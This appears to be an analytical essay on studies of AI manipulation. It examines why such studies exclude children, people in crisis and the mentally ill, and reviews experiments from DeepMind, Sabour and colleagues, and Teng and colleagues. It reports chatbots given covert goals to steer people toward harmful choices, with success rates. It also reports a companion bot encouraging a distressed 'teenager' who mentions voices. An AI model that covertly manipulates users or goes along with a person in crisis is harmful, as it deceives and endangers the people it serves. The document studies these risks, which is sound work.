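# Vulnerable people and long-term exposure in studies of AI manipulation: what their exclusion hides, and whether estimates can be corrected

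## What is excluded from AI manipulation studies, and why?

Research on AI manipulation tries to measure how far an AI system can change what people believe or do by means other than giving them good reasons. Much of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers talk briefly to a chatbot. These experiments usually exclude children, people in crisis and people with mental health conditions, and they seldom follow anyone beyond a single session. Outside the experiments, nearly all of these people can use chatbots for as long as they like, so the results cover only some of the people and lengths of use that developers and regulators want to know about.

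### One experiment and its vocabulary

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the public-policy version, a participant rates a policy from 0 to 100 and then chats with the model for at least five exchanges. The participant doesn't know that the model's goal is to push them for or against the policy. Afterwards they rate the policy again and get the chance to sign a petition and to donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that the researchers invented. The researchers then reveal what was going on through a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

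About a third of the participants are in a control group that reads arguments on flip cards instead of talking to the model. The cards are one-sided, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It probably understates the effect relative to no influence at all.

Manipulation here means influence on beliefs or choices that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Persuasion is broader and includes honest argument. A capability estimate is a measurement of how far an AI system can shift people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control condition. For example, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 adults used a chatbot adviser that in some groups had a hidden incentive to steer them towards a bad option. On emotional dilemmas, such as a quarrel with a close friend,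 people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the agent with the hidden incentive, and in 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. The difference, 29.5 percentage points, is a capability estimate.

That number concerns efficacy, meaning how much people change. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and using them more often doesn't always change people more. When the DeepMind team told its model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When the team gave it only the covert goal, the rate was 8.8%. Yet both versions beat the flip cards on most measures in that domain, with no significant difference between the two versions. Efficacy figures also count every change of mind, including those that honest arguments produced, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive"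 efficacy.

Eligibility criteria are the rules that decide who may enter a study. The target population is the group the conclusions are meant to cover, which for a general-purpose chatbot is roughly everybody who uses it. Leaving out part of that population distorts the estimated effect when the missing people differ from the participants in an effect modifier, a characteristic such as loneliness that changes the size of the effect. Country may be an effect modifier, since outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests in the DeepMind data. But those tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often people changed their answers, so they can't separate a stronger effect of the chatbot from a greater readiness to change answers regardless of what happens in between.

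### Rule, recruitment and duration

Exclusions by rule are the easiest to see because they are written in the study protocol and specify who is left out. Sabour and colleagues, for instance, admitted only people over 18 with no current physical or mental illness.

Exclusion by recruitment leaves no such trace. DeepMind recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, which pay people for small online tasks. Sabour and colleagues used one such platform, Prolific, and posters on the Chinese social network WeChat. People who never sign up for paid online studies won't appear in the data, even if they meet the eligibility criteria. Many crowd workers are presumably lonely or depressed, so a study without health screening will include some vulnerable people. It seems much less likely to include someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, or someone who has stopped replying to anyone except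 a chatbot.

Short studies exclude long-term exposure to the chatbot being tested, but not necessarily people who have used other chatbots for a long time. Sabour and colleagues' experiment took about an hour. Someone who had confided in a companion app for six months could well have taken part, but they would have had no shared history with the test chatbot and no attachment for it to exploit. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that later work might cover, and Sabour and colleagues leave the long-term effects of AI influence to future research.

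These studies miss a fifteen-year-old who talks to the same AI character every night because they set an age limit, recruit through crowd-working platforms, and have participants spend an hour with an unfamiliar bot. Dropping the age limit would not bring that teenager onto a crowd-working platform, and a teenager who did join would still not be tested with a familiar character or over a long period.

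### The principles

Most of these exclusions stem from the Belmont Report of 1979. A US national commission wrote it with past abuses in mind, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the text as *Read the Belmont Report*. Akbulut and colleagues cite it when they explain that their experiment stops short of real harm because they consider it indefensible to inflict such harm on participants.

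The report rests on three principles. Under one of them, respect for persons, researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protect those whose capacity to do so is reduced, "even to the point of excluding them" from activities that may harm them. This passage best supports screening. But under the same paragraph, the amount of protection should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit, and any judgement that a person lacks autonomy should be reviewed periodically. Excluding everyone with a diagnosis is much cruder than this approach.

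Beneficence means doing no harm, and getting as much benefit for as little harm as possible. Manipulation studies are hard to justify by this standard, because participants gain nothing but payment from receiving bad advice, and all the other benefits go to other people. The commission recognized the general problem that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and someone has to bear the risk while researchers learn it.

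The Belmont Report's principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Under this principle, researchers should recruit adults before children, and less burdened groups before people already burdened by illness or confinement, unless the research bears directly on the condition of the group in question. The report also warns against choosing people for "their manipulability" when the problem under study gives no reason to. That warning is easy to follow in most fields, but manipulability is the problem under study here, so researchers have a scientific reason to seek out easily swayed people, which would otherwise look like exploitation.

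### From principles to regulations

US regulations turn these principles into requirements for studies. Part 46 of Title 45 (eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*) applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that funds its own study may fall outside it. An internal committee chaired by independent academics reviewed DeepMind's experiment, and the University of Hong Kong's ethics committee reviewed the one by Sabour and colleagues. The US rules still show where the pressure to exclude people comes from.

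Federal regulation requires an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve a study, to give special attention to people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The regulation's examples are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. It doesn't list loneliness, bereavement, or depression as such. For the groups it does name, it calls for additional safeguards, not exclusion. So when a study rejects every adult with a psychiatric diagnosis, the researchers or their board chose to do that, and federal law didn't require it.

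Most exclusions depend on one threshold, minimal risk. A study meets it if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no greater, in probability and size, than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. If a teenager already spends hours a day with a companion chatbot, one could argue that another hour adds nothing out of the ordinary, though others could object that a dangerous habit is a poor standard for what researchers may do to a child.

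Some studies below the threshold have an even easier route. The regulation exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from its ordinary requirements if they involve adults who agree in advance, are brief and harmless, and are unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. An online game is one of its examples. According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), guidance from a federal advisory committee, the exemption is for research where board review would add little protection. Nothing here forbids a three-month study with adolescents, but it would need full review and cost far more to run, while a short session with consenting adults might need hardly any review. Incentives of this sort probably explain a lot of research design.

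### Children

HHS's *Common Rule Subpart D* adds protections for children in research that HHS conducts or supports. Children can't legally consent, so their parents give permission and the child gives assent, which requires actively agreeing, not just failing to object. A review board can waive assent in some cases, such as when the children are too young to be meaningfully consulted. The benign-intervention exemption does not apply to research with children.

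Subpart D then sorts studies into four categories. The last column of the table below is an assessment of which category a covert manipulation session with healthy teenagers would fall into.

| Section | Kind of study | Parental permission | Does the session fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | One parent can be enough | Yes, if the board accepts that the risk is minimal |
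| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | One parent can be enough | Hardly, since the child gains nothing |
| 46.406 | Slightly more than minimal risk, no direct benefit, but vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Normally both parents | Doubtful, since being fifteen is not a disorder |
| 46.407 | None of the above, but a chance to understand or prevent a serious problem for children's health or welfare | Normally both parents | Possibly, after expert advice, public comment and a decision by the Secretary of HHS |

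In practice, a researcher must therefore either persuade a board that the risk is minimal or take the case to a cabinet member. Requiring parental permission also filters the sample, because a teenager who hides a chatbot relationship from their parents is unlikely to bring home a form about it. That teenager may be the one the researchers most need to hear from. A board may waive permission where it would not protect the child, provided the researchers put another safeguard in its place. The regulation gives neglected or abused children as an example.

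### Consent to a hidden purpose

Everything so far would also apply to a stressful memory test, but manipulation studies have an extra difficulty. Informed consent normally includes explaining the purpose of the research. Participants who know that the chatbot is trying to steer them are no longer in the situation under study, so researchers have to withhold some of that explanation.

Both documents allow this within limits. Under the Belmont Report, incomplete disclosure is acceptable only if the research truly needs it, it hides no risk that is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants afterwards. The federal regulation lets a board approve altered consent only when, among other things, the whole study involves no more than minimal risk. These limits can exclude vulnerable people, because a manipulation study needs deception and including someone in crisis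 might push the risk above minimal. Other kinds of research can respond to higher risk by telling participants more, but doing so in a manipulation study would spoil the measurement.

Professional rules also restrict deception. According to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Summary, APA ethical principles*, the American Psychological Association's code permits deception only if no alternative will work, and never where it is likely to cause pain or other suffering. The research-ethics project PREPARED argued in comments on international guidelines that deceit can wrong participants even when it doesn't harm them.

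These studies therefore depend heavily on debriefing. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition of debriefing as telling participants the experiment's true purpose and removing possible harmful effects of the deception. After a manipulation study, debriefing must also undo the result, because a successful session leaves someone believing or preferring something for bad reasons. Sabour and colleagues told participants which choices had been best and why the others might hurt them. DeepMind's quiz checks that participants have understood the disclosure, which doesn't show that their beliefs have moved back. It is hard to guess how well either method would work on a frightened or delusional person, and a careful ethics board won't want researchers to find out by trying.

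Long studies make this worse. Under the association's older guidance, reproduced on the Athabasca page, investigators who delay the explanation have a special responsibility to monitor for damaging consequences. The delay is trivial in a one-hour session, but over three months of nightly conversation, the researchers would be hiding the purpose of the relationship from the participant the whole time.

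### The price of protection

Medical ethics has recently moved away from excluding vulnerable people by default. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research and applies to chatbot experiments only by analogy, but the same reasoning holds for them. According to slides in the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), default exclusion has left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge", and the revised text requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration* notes that the revision also treats vulnerability as fixed, contextual or dynamic. A person may be vulnerable in the month after a divorce but not a year later, and screening by diagnosis will miss that.

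The principle of justice thus supports both excluding adolescents from manipulation studies and including them. Excluding them spares them a burden, but it also leaves them, their parents and the companies that serve them without evidence about adolescents' own risk, while the chatbots remain in use. Review boards are badly placed to correct this because they only review studies that someone has proposed.

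How much these exclusions matter depends on effects that the experiments don't measure. Suppose researchers measure a 10-point shift among the adults they admit, and one user in ten belongs to a group they left out. If that group also shifts by 10 points, the average over all users is 10, and the exclusion doesn't change the estimate. If the group shifts by 40 points, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13. The estimate is then only 3 points too low, but it hides a group that the chatbot affects four times as strongly as the adults studied. Both averages still describe a single session. The remaining questions are whether the missing effects are small and, if they aren't, whether researchers can correct the estimate with evidence from elsewhere or can only bound it, that is, give limits between which the true value must lie.

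## Who and what do the main studies leave out?

Correcting an estimate for missing people requires knowing who is missing, and researchers document this very unevenly. The table below compares three papers, by Akbulut and colleagues, by Sabour and colleagues, and by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026). In the third, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people talked with a chatbot about misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The researchers were secretly using the chatbot to try to change how immoral the participants thought these misdeeds were.

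| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK, 2,762 in India | 233 speakers of English or Chinese | 53 people with a mean age of 23, recruited at the University of Hong Kong |
| Eligibility | No rules reported beyond recruitment through crowd-working platforms | Over 18, some experience with AI assistants, no current physical or mental illness | Healthy, no reported history of mental disorder or head trauma, not studying psychology |
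| Exposure | One session, at least five exchanges | One session of about an hour, three conversations of at least ten turns | One session of about 55 minutes, eight five-minute chats, four of them persuasive |
| Subject matter | Public policy, investing, food supplements | Purchases, emotional dilemmas | Moral judgements |
| Follow-up | None reported | None | 47 people after 14–16 days |
| What the authors say about missing people | They suggest vulnerable populations as a subject for future work | They excluded ill people to spare them distress, and don't list this as a limitation | Nothing |

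Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the largest study, give the least information about eligibility. They report neither a minimum age nor a health screen. The sample probably includes very few minors, because crowd-working platforms generally admit only adults, but readers can't tell whether the researchers turned away people with a psychiatric diagnosis or never asked about one.

### The DeepMind experiments

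Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one on each of three topics (policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The policy studies are described above. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US, £1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

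Each study compared the flip cards with two chatbots. One was told to use manipulative tactics. The other was given a covert goal without being told to use such tactics, and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. One of the main outcomes was whether a participant "flipped", meaning that they began on the side opposite the one the chatbot or cards promoted and ended on the promoted side. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

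| Subject | Flipped after flip cards | Flipped after chatbot with covert goal | Flipped after chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the chatbot told to manipulate added about 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in public policy and 9 in health. In health, the version with only a covert goal was no better than the cards at flipping beliefs and significantly worse at strengthening beliefs people already held.

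In health, 55% of participants flipped after talking to the manipulative chatbot, more than the 49% in public policy. The health effect looks small largely because the health cards were so persuasive, so it doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The researchers presented these cards as focus-group reviews, which they suggest may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, perhaps partly because of the model's safety training on medical topics.

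Behaviour changed less than belief. In finance, 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52% after the cards. In public policy, 40% signed a petition, compared with 34%, while the difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, neither kind of commitment changed significantly. A move as small as 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale also counts as a flip.

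In the policy studies, Americans strengthened their beliefs and donated more often than Britons. Indian participants were more likely than the others to make both kinds of commitment in public policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The UK and the US differed significantly in five of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix (the main text gives a total of 14). These comparisons and those with India pool the experimental conditions, so they don't isolate the chatbot's effect.

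Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. By the same reasoning, results from healthy people may not hold for depressed people in the same city, but they don't make that point. They mention vulnerable populations once in their suggestions for future work, as people whom highly personalized or subliminal techniques might exploit. They separately list mental health, companionship and romance as further settings to test. They don't say in either place whether their sample included vulnerable people.

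Research ethics limited the chatbot's behaviour as well as the choice of participants. With simulated participants, the team could prompt the model to act more adversarially than was acceptable with humans. The human results therefore leave out the harshest manipulation and some of the people most exposed to it. But the study may also have made its participants easier to manipulate, because they could not leave the browser window to look things up, as a sceptical user at home would.

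### A screened sample

Sabour and colleagues report their eligibility rules much more fully. Their health screen also excluded people undergoing treatment. Everyone else filled in questionnaires on personality, self-esteem and social support. The researchers then assigned each participant to either financial or emotional scenarios and to one of three advisers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The neutral adviser tried to help. The manipulative adviser earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality scores.

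Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the user wanted a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication or a place to buy clothes online, and the harmful options were a probable scam, an overpriced product and a product with hidden subscription costs. In the emotional scenarios, the user was struggling with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend or criticism at work, and the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

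The researchers counted a shift as negative when a participant moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Scenarios | Neutral adviser | Manipulative adviser | Manipulative adviser with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no detectable difference here. The plain manipulative adviser raised the rate by 33 points in the financial scenarios, slightly more than in the emotional ones. These gaps are hard to compare with DeepMind's because the baseline here is a helpful adviser, while DeepMind's is a stack of one-sided cards. A helpful adviser presumably prevents some bad choices that people would have made alone, so these gaps probably overstate the harm relative to no conversation. DeepMind's gaps probably understate it.

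The study is also small, with 37 to 41 people in each of its six groups. Each person made three decisions, and the simple comparisons treat these as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The effect is still strong in both kinds of scenario in a separate model that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person, so the main result looks sound.

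It is less clear who the results apply to. The researchers based the emotional scenarios on material from mental health forums, but they screened out anyone with a current mental illness, and so presumably many of the people who write on such forums. Participants also judged what a fictional user should do, not what they would do themselves. Someone who thinks "venting" is fine for an imaginary office worker would not necessarily blame themselves for their own problems if a chatbot encouraged them to. Self-blame might be far more attractive to a person with depression, though they may already have heard this advice challenged in therapy.

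The sample is also narrow in less obvious ways. About 71% of participants had studied at undergraduate or postgraduate level, and the average age in each group was between 29 and 33. Of the 326 people who registered, 233 were included in the analysis. That is a loss of 93 people, but the reasons given (leaving after the first survey, failing an attention check, breaking the guidelines) account for 103, so at least one count must be wrong. Whatever the exact number, people who can't concentrate or who give up easily were more likely to drop out, and both traits are common in depression.

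At least the financial result has support from another study. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of optimal choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also steered people towards it, but significantly less effectively.

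Three experiments on money found effects of around 30 points, although they used different outcomes and baselines, so the agreement may be partly luck. I would be surprised if ordinary adults were hard to steer in such tasks. But the agreement provides no evidence about people all three designs might miss.

### The one follow-up

Of the three teams in the table, only Teng and colleagues contacted participants again. Their chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated a misdeed above 5 on a nine-point scale of immorality, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. In the control chats, participants discussed neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

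Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the ratings that the chatbot was trying to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the control misdeeds also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Subtracting this drift leaves a shift of 0.47 points on both occasions, so retention, the share of a session's effect that remains after a given interval, was about 100% after two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as having grown, but it grew only in the ratings before this subtraction.

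That is a striking figure for a five-minute chat, but 47 people are too few to estimate it precisely. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

The follow-up shows how long the effect of one session can last in young, healthy people, but not what happens when the chatbot returns to the subject every evening. None of the three studies in the table gave participants a second session, though other researchers have run four-week trials of chatbot use.

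### Why screening leaks

A health screen removes fewer people than its wording suggests, because it relies on what people report about themselves. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes an experiment in which researchers offered people $5, $10 or $20 to take part in a study. They told some people that they were eligible only if they had recently had a flu shot, and others that they were eligible only if they hadn't. For another group, eligibility didn't depend on the answer, so the researchers used that group's answers to estimate the true vaccination rate. When they compared the other groups' answers with this estimate, they found significant deception by ineligible people who wanted to join.

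People who want the roughly £8 that Sabour and colleagues paid have the same financial motive to hide a mental illness diagnosis, if they know or guess that it would exclude them. They may also not want to disclose it to strangers, since mental illness is a much more sensitive subject than flu shots.

Screening also misses vulnerable people who answer honestly. Some have undiagnosed depression, and others are vulnerable for reasons that aren't illnesses, such as loneliness or a recent bereavement.

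How much this matters depends on how common such conditions are on crowd-working platforms. Depression rates there are hard to measure because careless respondents and bots can distort the questionnaire results. Suppose that 20% of a study's applicants have a condition that the screen should catch, and that half of them don't report it. Out of every 100 applicants, the study admits 80 people without the condition and 10 with it, so 11% of the supposedly healthy sample has the condition. In a sample of 233, that would be about 26 people.

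Leakage also complicates any later correction. Suppose the screened sample shifts by 10 points on average, and other evidence indicates that people with the condition shift by 40 on average. An analyst who assumes the screen removed everyone with the condition would calculate the average for all applicants as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 points. But the 10-point average already includes some people with the condition, so those without it must have shifted by only 6.25 on average. The correct average is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 40 = 13. Ignoring the leakage would double the correction, from 3 points to 6.

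### Thinly represented or absent

Leakage helps in one respect, because some vulnerable adults have probably taken part even in screened experiments. The DeepMind data likely also include older people and people with little education, though perhaps in small numbers.

When a study includes few vulnerable people, its estimates for them are imprecise. In DeepMind's policy studies, roughly 530 people in each condition initially opposed the position promoted to them, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the difference between the chatbot and the cards. If a fifth of them were depressed, an analysis of that group alone would have a margin of about 13 points. That might be precise enough to detect an effect of 18 points, but not to show whether depressed people are somewhat more susceptible than others. Combining the three subject areas, or recruiting more people with depression,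 would improve precision.

Researchers can only do this if they know which participants are depressed. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about AI literacy, attitudes to AI, financial knowledge and risk-taking, and interest in their own health, but not about mood or loneliness. Adding a few questions to their study of 10,101 people would have taken little effort, and might have revealed more about vulnerable adults than any screened experiment of a few hundred. Sabour and colleagues did measure self-esteem and social support, and Teng and colleagues asked about emotional dependence on chatbots, so researchers can use their data to distinguish more vulnerable participants from less vulnerable ones, although both groups are small.

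Other groups are absent, or so rare that the data can't be used to learn about them. Children are the clearest example. A fifteen-year-old who lied about their age might have joined an online study, but the study would have recorded them as an adult. People in an acute crisis are probably missing too, and researchers who noticed such a participant would have good reason to stop the session. For these groups, the studies lack overlap (also called positivity), the condition that every kind of person in the target population also appears in the study. Recruiting another 100,000 crowd workers in the same way would make the estimates for adults more precise, but these groups would still be missing.

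The main studies also leave out some conditions of use in the same sense. They don't cover long-term use of a chatbot, and adding more first conversations would not fill that gap. They also don't test a chatbot that speaks. DeepMind's experiments used only text, and in Teng and colleagues' study people spoke but the chatbot answered in writing.

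## Are the excluded people easier to manipulate?

A chatbot may well move the excluded people further than it moves the adults in these studies. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper about chatbots, puts "the lonely, the vulnerable, with poor social networks" at the highest risk of manipulation, but it assumes this without testing it.

### Three meanings of "more vulnerable"

Someone may be more vulnerable because the same conversation sways them more, because being swayed by the same amount harms them more, or because they have more of these conversations. Only the first introduces error into a one-session estimate of an AI's ability to manipulate people. The other two do not affect the estimate, but they make it a poor guide to how much harm manipulation does.

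Suppose a chatbot persuades 10 in every 100 people to spend £300 on a worthless course, whoever they are. Among 1,000 people with savings, 100 buy the course and 2 of them then miss a rent payment. Among 1,000 people who live from one payday to the next, 100 also buy it, and 50 of them miss a rent payment. The two groups are equally easy to persuade, but the harm is 25 times greater in the poorer group. If the chatbot were half as persuasive with the poorer group, 25 of them would still miss a rent payment.

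Repeated exposure increases this harm. If the poorer group hears the pitch in three conversations, and each has a one-in-ten chance of persuading anyone who hasn't bought yet, 271 people buy the course and about 135 miss a payment. An experiment that measured purchases after one conversation would still correctly find a 10% purchase rate in both groups.

### Children and teenagers

To resist manipulation, people have to notice that the speaker may want something from them, then wait long enough to check. Children are still learning to do both. In Stanford's interview *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan says that teenagers' prefrontal cortex, which is crucial for impulse control, is still developing, and that they tend to form intense attachments. But she also says that children aren't irrational and that they know AI companions are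 fantasy.

Some young people judge chatbots by standards that a manipulator could easily meet. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 10- to 18-year-olds built their own bots, and some seemed to judge a bot's trustworthiness by whether it served its purpose, not by whether its answers were correct. The Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) generally trusted chatbots a lot, whatever their psychological traits. One said they would definitely believe a chatbot if it contradicted an answer they were unsure of. These students mainly used AI for schoolwork, though, and tended to avoid emotional conversations with it.

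Adults are not obviously better than children at resisting an AI that argues for something false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants got no feedback on their answers, the AI persuaded them 48% of the time.

The clearest sign of an age difference comes from research on robots. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* reports that children under ten tend to conform to a robot's opinion, while adults have resisted in many studies. This suggests that young children are more easily swayed than adults, but the evidence is about young children and robots, not teenagers and language models.

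An experiment with older adolescents gave a different result. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, had 113 teenagers, mostly around 17, play a game in which each key press inflates a virtual balloon. A bigger balloon earns more points but can burst. Everyone played both alone and with an avatar, which urged caution in one group and risk in the other. With the cautious avatar, the average number of presses fell from 1,158 to 1,042, or about 10%. With the avatar that urged risk, the average barely changed, from 1,204 to 1,202.

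So these teenagers followed the good advice and ignored the bad. In an earlier experiment that Di Dio and colleagues built on, undergraduates took more risks when a robot encouraged them to, which is the opposite of what we would expect if teenagers were easier to manipulate. But the comparison is loose, because the newer study used avatars instead of a robot and included no adults. The teenagers' result is also imprecise. If the comparison for the risk-urging avatar is about as noisy as the one for the cautious avatar, the data are compatible with an increase in risk-taking of nearly 8%. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that the teenagers may have taken extra risks when alone because they were exploring the game. That would hide an effect of the bad advice and exaggerate the effect of the good advice.

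The avatars also spoke from a script. The closest evidence on language-model chatbots comes from Kim, Xie and Yang's *I am here for you* (2025). They showed 284 pairs of parents and 11- to 15-year-olds two transcripts in which a chatbot helps a student whose classmates have ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot is warm and promises to be there for the student. In the other, it is supportive but mentions that AI has no feelings. Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the other. They also felt closer to the warm one (3.6 against 2.8 on a five-point scale) and trusted it slightly more, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

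Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the other, by 5.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. They also scored 6.4 points higher on anxiety and 4.2 points higher on stress. Depressive symptoms didn't differ significantly, and the link with social isolation was weak. A third of the participants had received a mental health diagnosis, so the study included many young people whom a health screen would have excluded. But they read someone else's conversation, and the chatbot wasn't trying to change their minds. The results suggest which teenagers would spend more time with a warm chatbot, so they are much more useful for estimating exposure than for estimating the size of any change in their views.

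None of these studies tested adolescents and adults with the same persuader and the same control condition, so they can't show whether minors are easier to manipulate. Young children seem likely to be swayed more than adults, but the evidence could support a guess in either direction for a seventeen-year-old.

### People in crisis

A crisis plausibly narrows attention to ending the pain, so the person considers fewer options and cares less about later consequences. That would make them easier to persuade with an offer of immediate relief. Vasan says that people with conditions such as depression, bipolar disorder or susceptibility to psychosis may already struggle with rumination and compulsive behaviour, which an always-available AI companion can reinforce.

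Distress could also make people harder to manipulate. A severely depressed person may lack the energy to act on any advice, and a paranoid person may trust the chatbot less than others would. "In crisis" covers such different states that a single figure for the whole group might not mean much.

There seems to be no experimental evidence on whether the excluded people are easier to manipulate. Researchers from the non-profit Common Sense Media, working with Vasan, posed as teenagers and talked to three companion chatbots, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. One "teenager" said she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The companion replied that a trip there together sounded like a fun adventure. This is alarming, but it only shows what the chatbot will say. The user was a researcher, so the exchange didn't test how susceptible a real teenager would be.

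The companion in that exchange also had no goal of its own and went along with the user's idea. An experiment like DeepMind's would count such agreement as strengthening a belief, not flipping one, and would record no change in a user who was already completely convinced. A study designed to detect chatbots talking people out of their views could therefore miss much of what makes a chatbot dangerous to someone in crisis.

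### Lonely people

Lonely people may be easier to manipulate because they need connection. People who lack company are more inclined to see a mind in something that responds to them, and they may then trust it as they would a friend. One trial, summarized in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), partly supports this. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. People who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. But wanting connection isn't the same as being lonely, and the researchers couldn't randomize it. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

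Loneliness predicted even less in a study that followed people for longer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults roughly a year after a five-week experiment on chatbot use, to find out who had developed problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. Of the personal characteristics tested, including loneliness, impulsivity and mental health, only age was reliably associated with problematic use. People's earlier reasons for using AI did predict it, mainly when they went on to use AI to manage their feelings.

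A study of 114 people will often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.26, so loneliness may still matter somewhat. Problematic use is also different from manipulation. Still, if what people use a chatbot for matters more than how lonely they are, a loneliness questionnaire would be a poor way to find the people most at risk.

The evidence that lonely people get more exposure is more suggestive, although much of it comes from older technology. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews research finding that lonelier people spend more time on social media, which makes them lonelier. It also cites a finding that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT. Exposure also varies with age. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*,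 Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 25-year-old had a little over twice the odds of a 65-year-old.

None of this shows that a lonely person changes their mind more in a given conversation. DeepMind's study can't show it either, because the researchers didn't ask about loneliness.

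### Gradients in a screened sample

Sabour and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they measured self-esteem and social support, which vary even among healthy adults. If people with somewhat low self-esteem are easier to manipulate, the people the health screen excluded might be easier still.

Sabour and colleagues scored each decision as −1 if the participant moved to a harmful option, 1 if they moved to the best one and 0 otherwise. They estimated how this score varied with the type of adviser and the participant's traits. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in the financial scenarios (P = 0.03). Each point on the self-esteem scale corresponded to a difference of 0.02 in the score, so a ten-point gap corresponds to about 0.2, a third of the manipulative adviser's effect.

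In the emotional scenarios, where self-esteem would seem more relevant, the association was weaker and not significant (P = 0.40). Social support and emotional stability did not reliably predict outcomes in either kind of scenario. Several other results were close to significant. Participants who trusted AI more made somewhat worse financial decisions (P = 0.09), as did those who worked neither full-time nor part-time (P = 0.08). The paper calls this second group unemployed, but the table labels them "other", and there were only 14 of them. People who scored high on affective commitment, which the researchers link to emotional reactivity, did somewhat worse in the emotional scenarios (P = 0.08).

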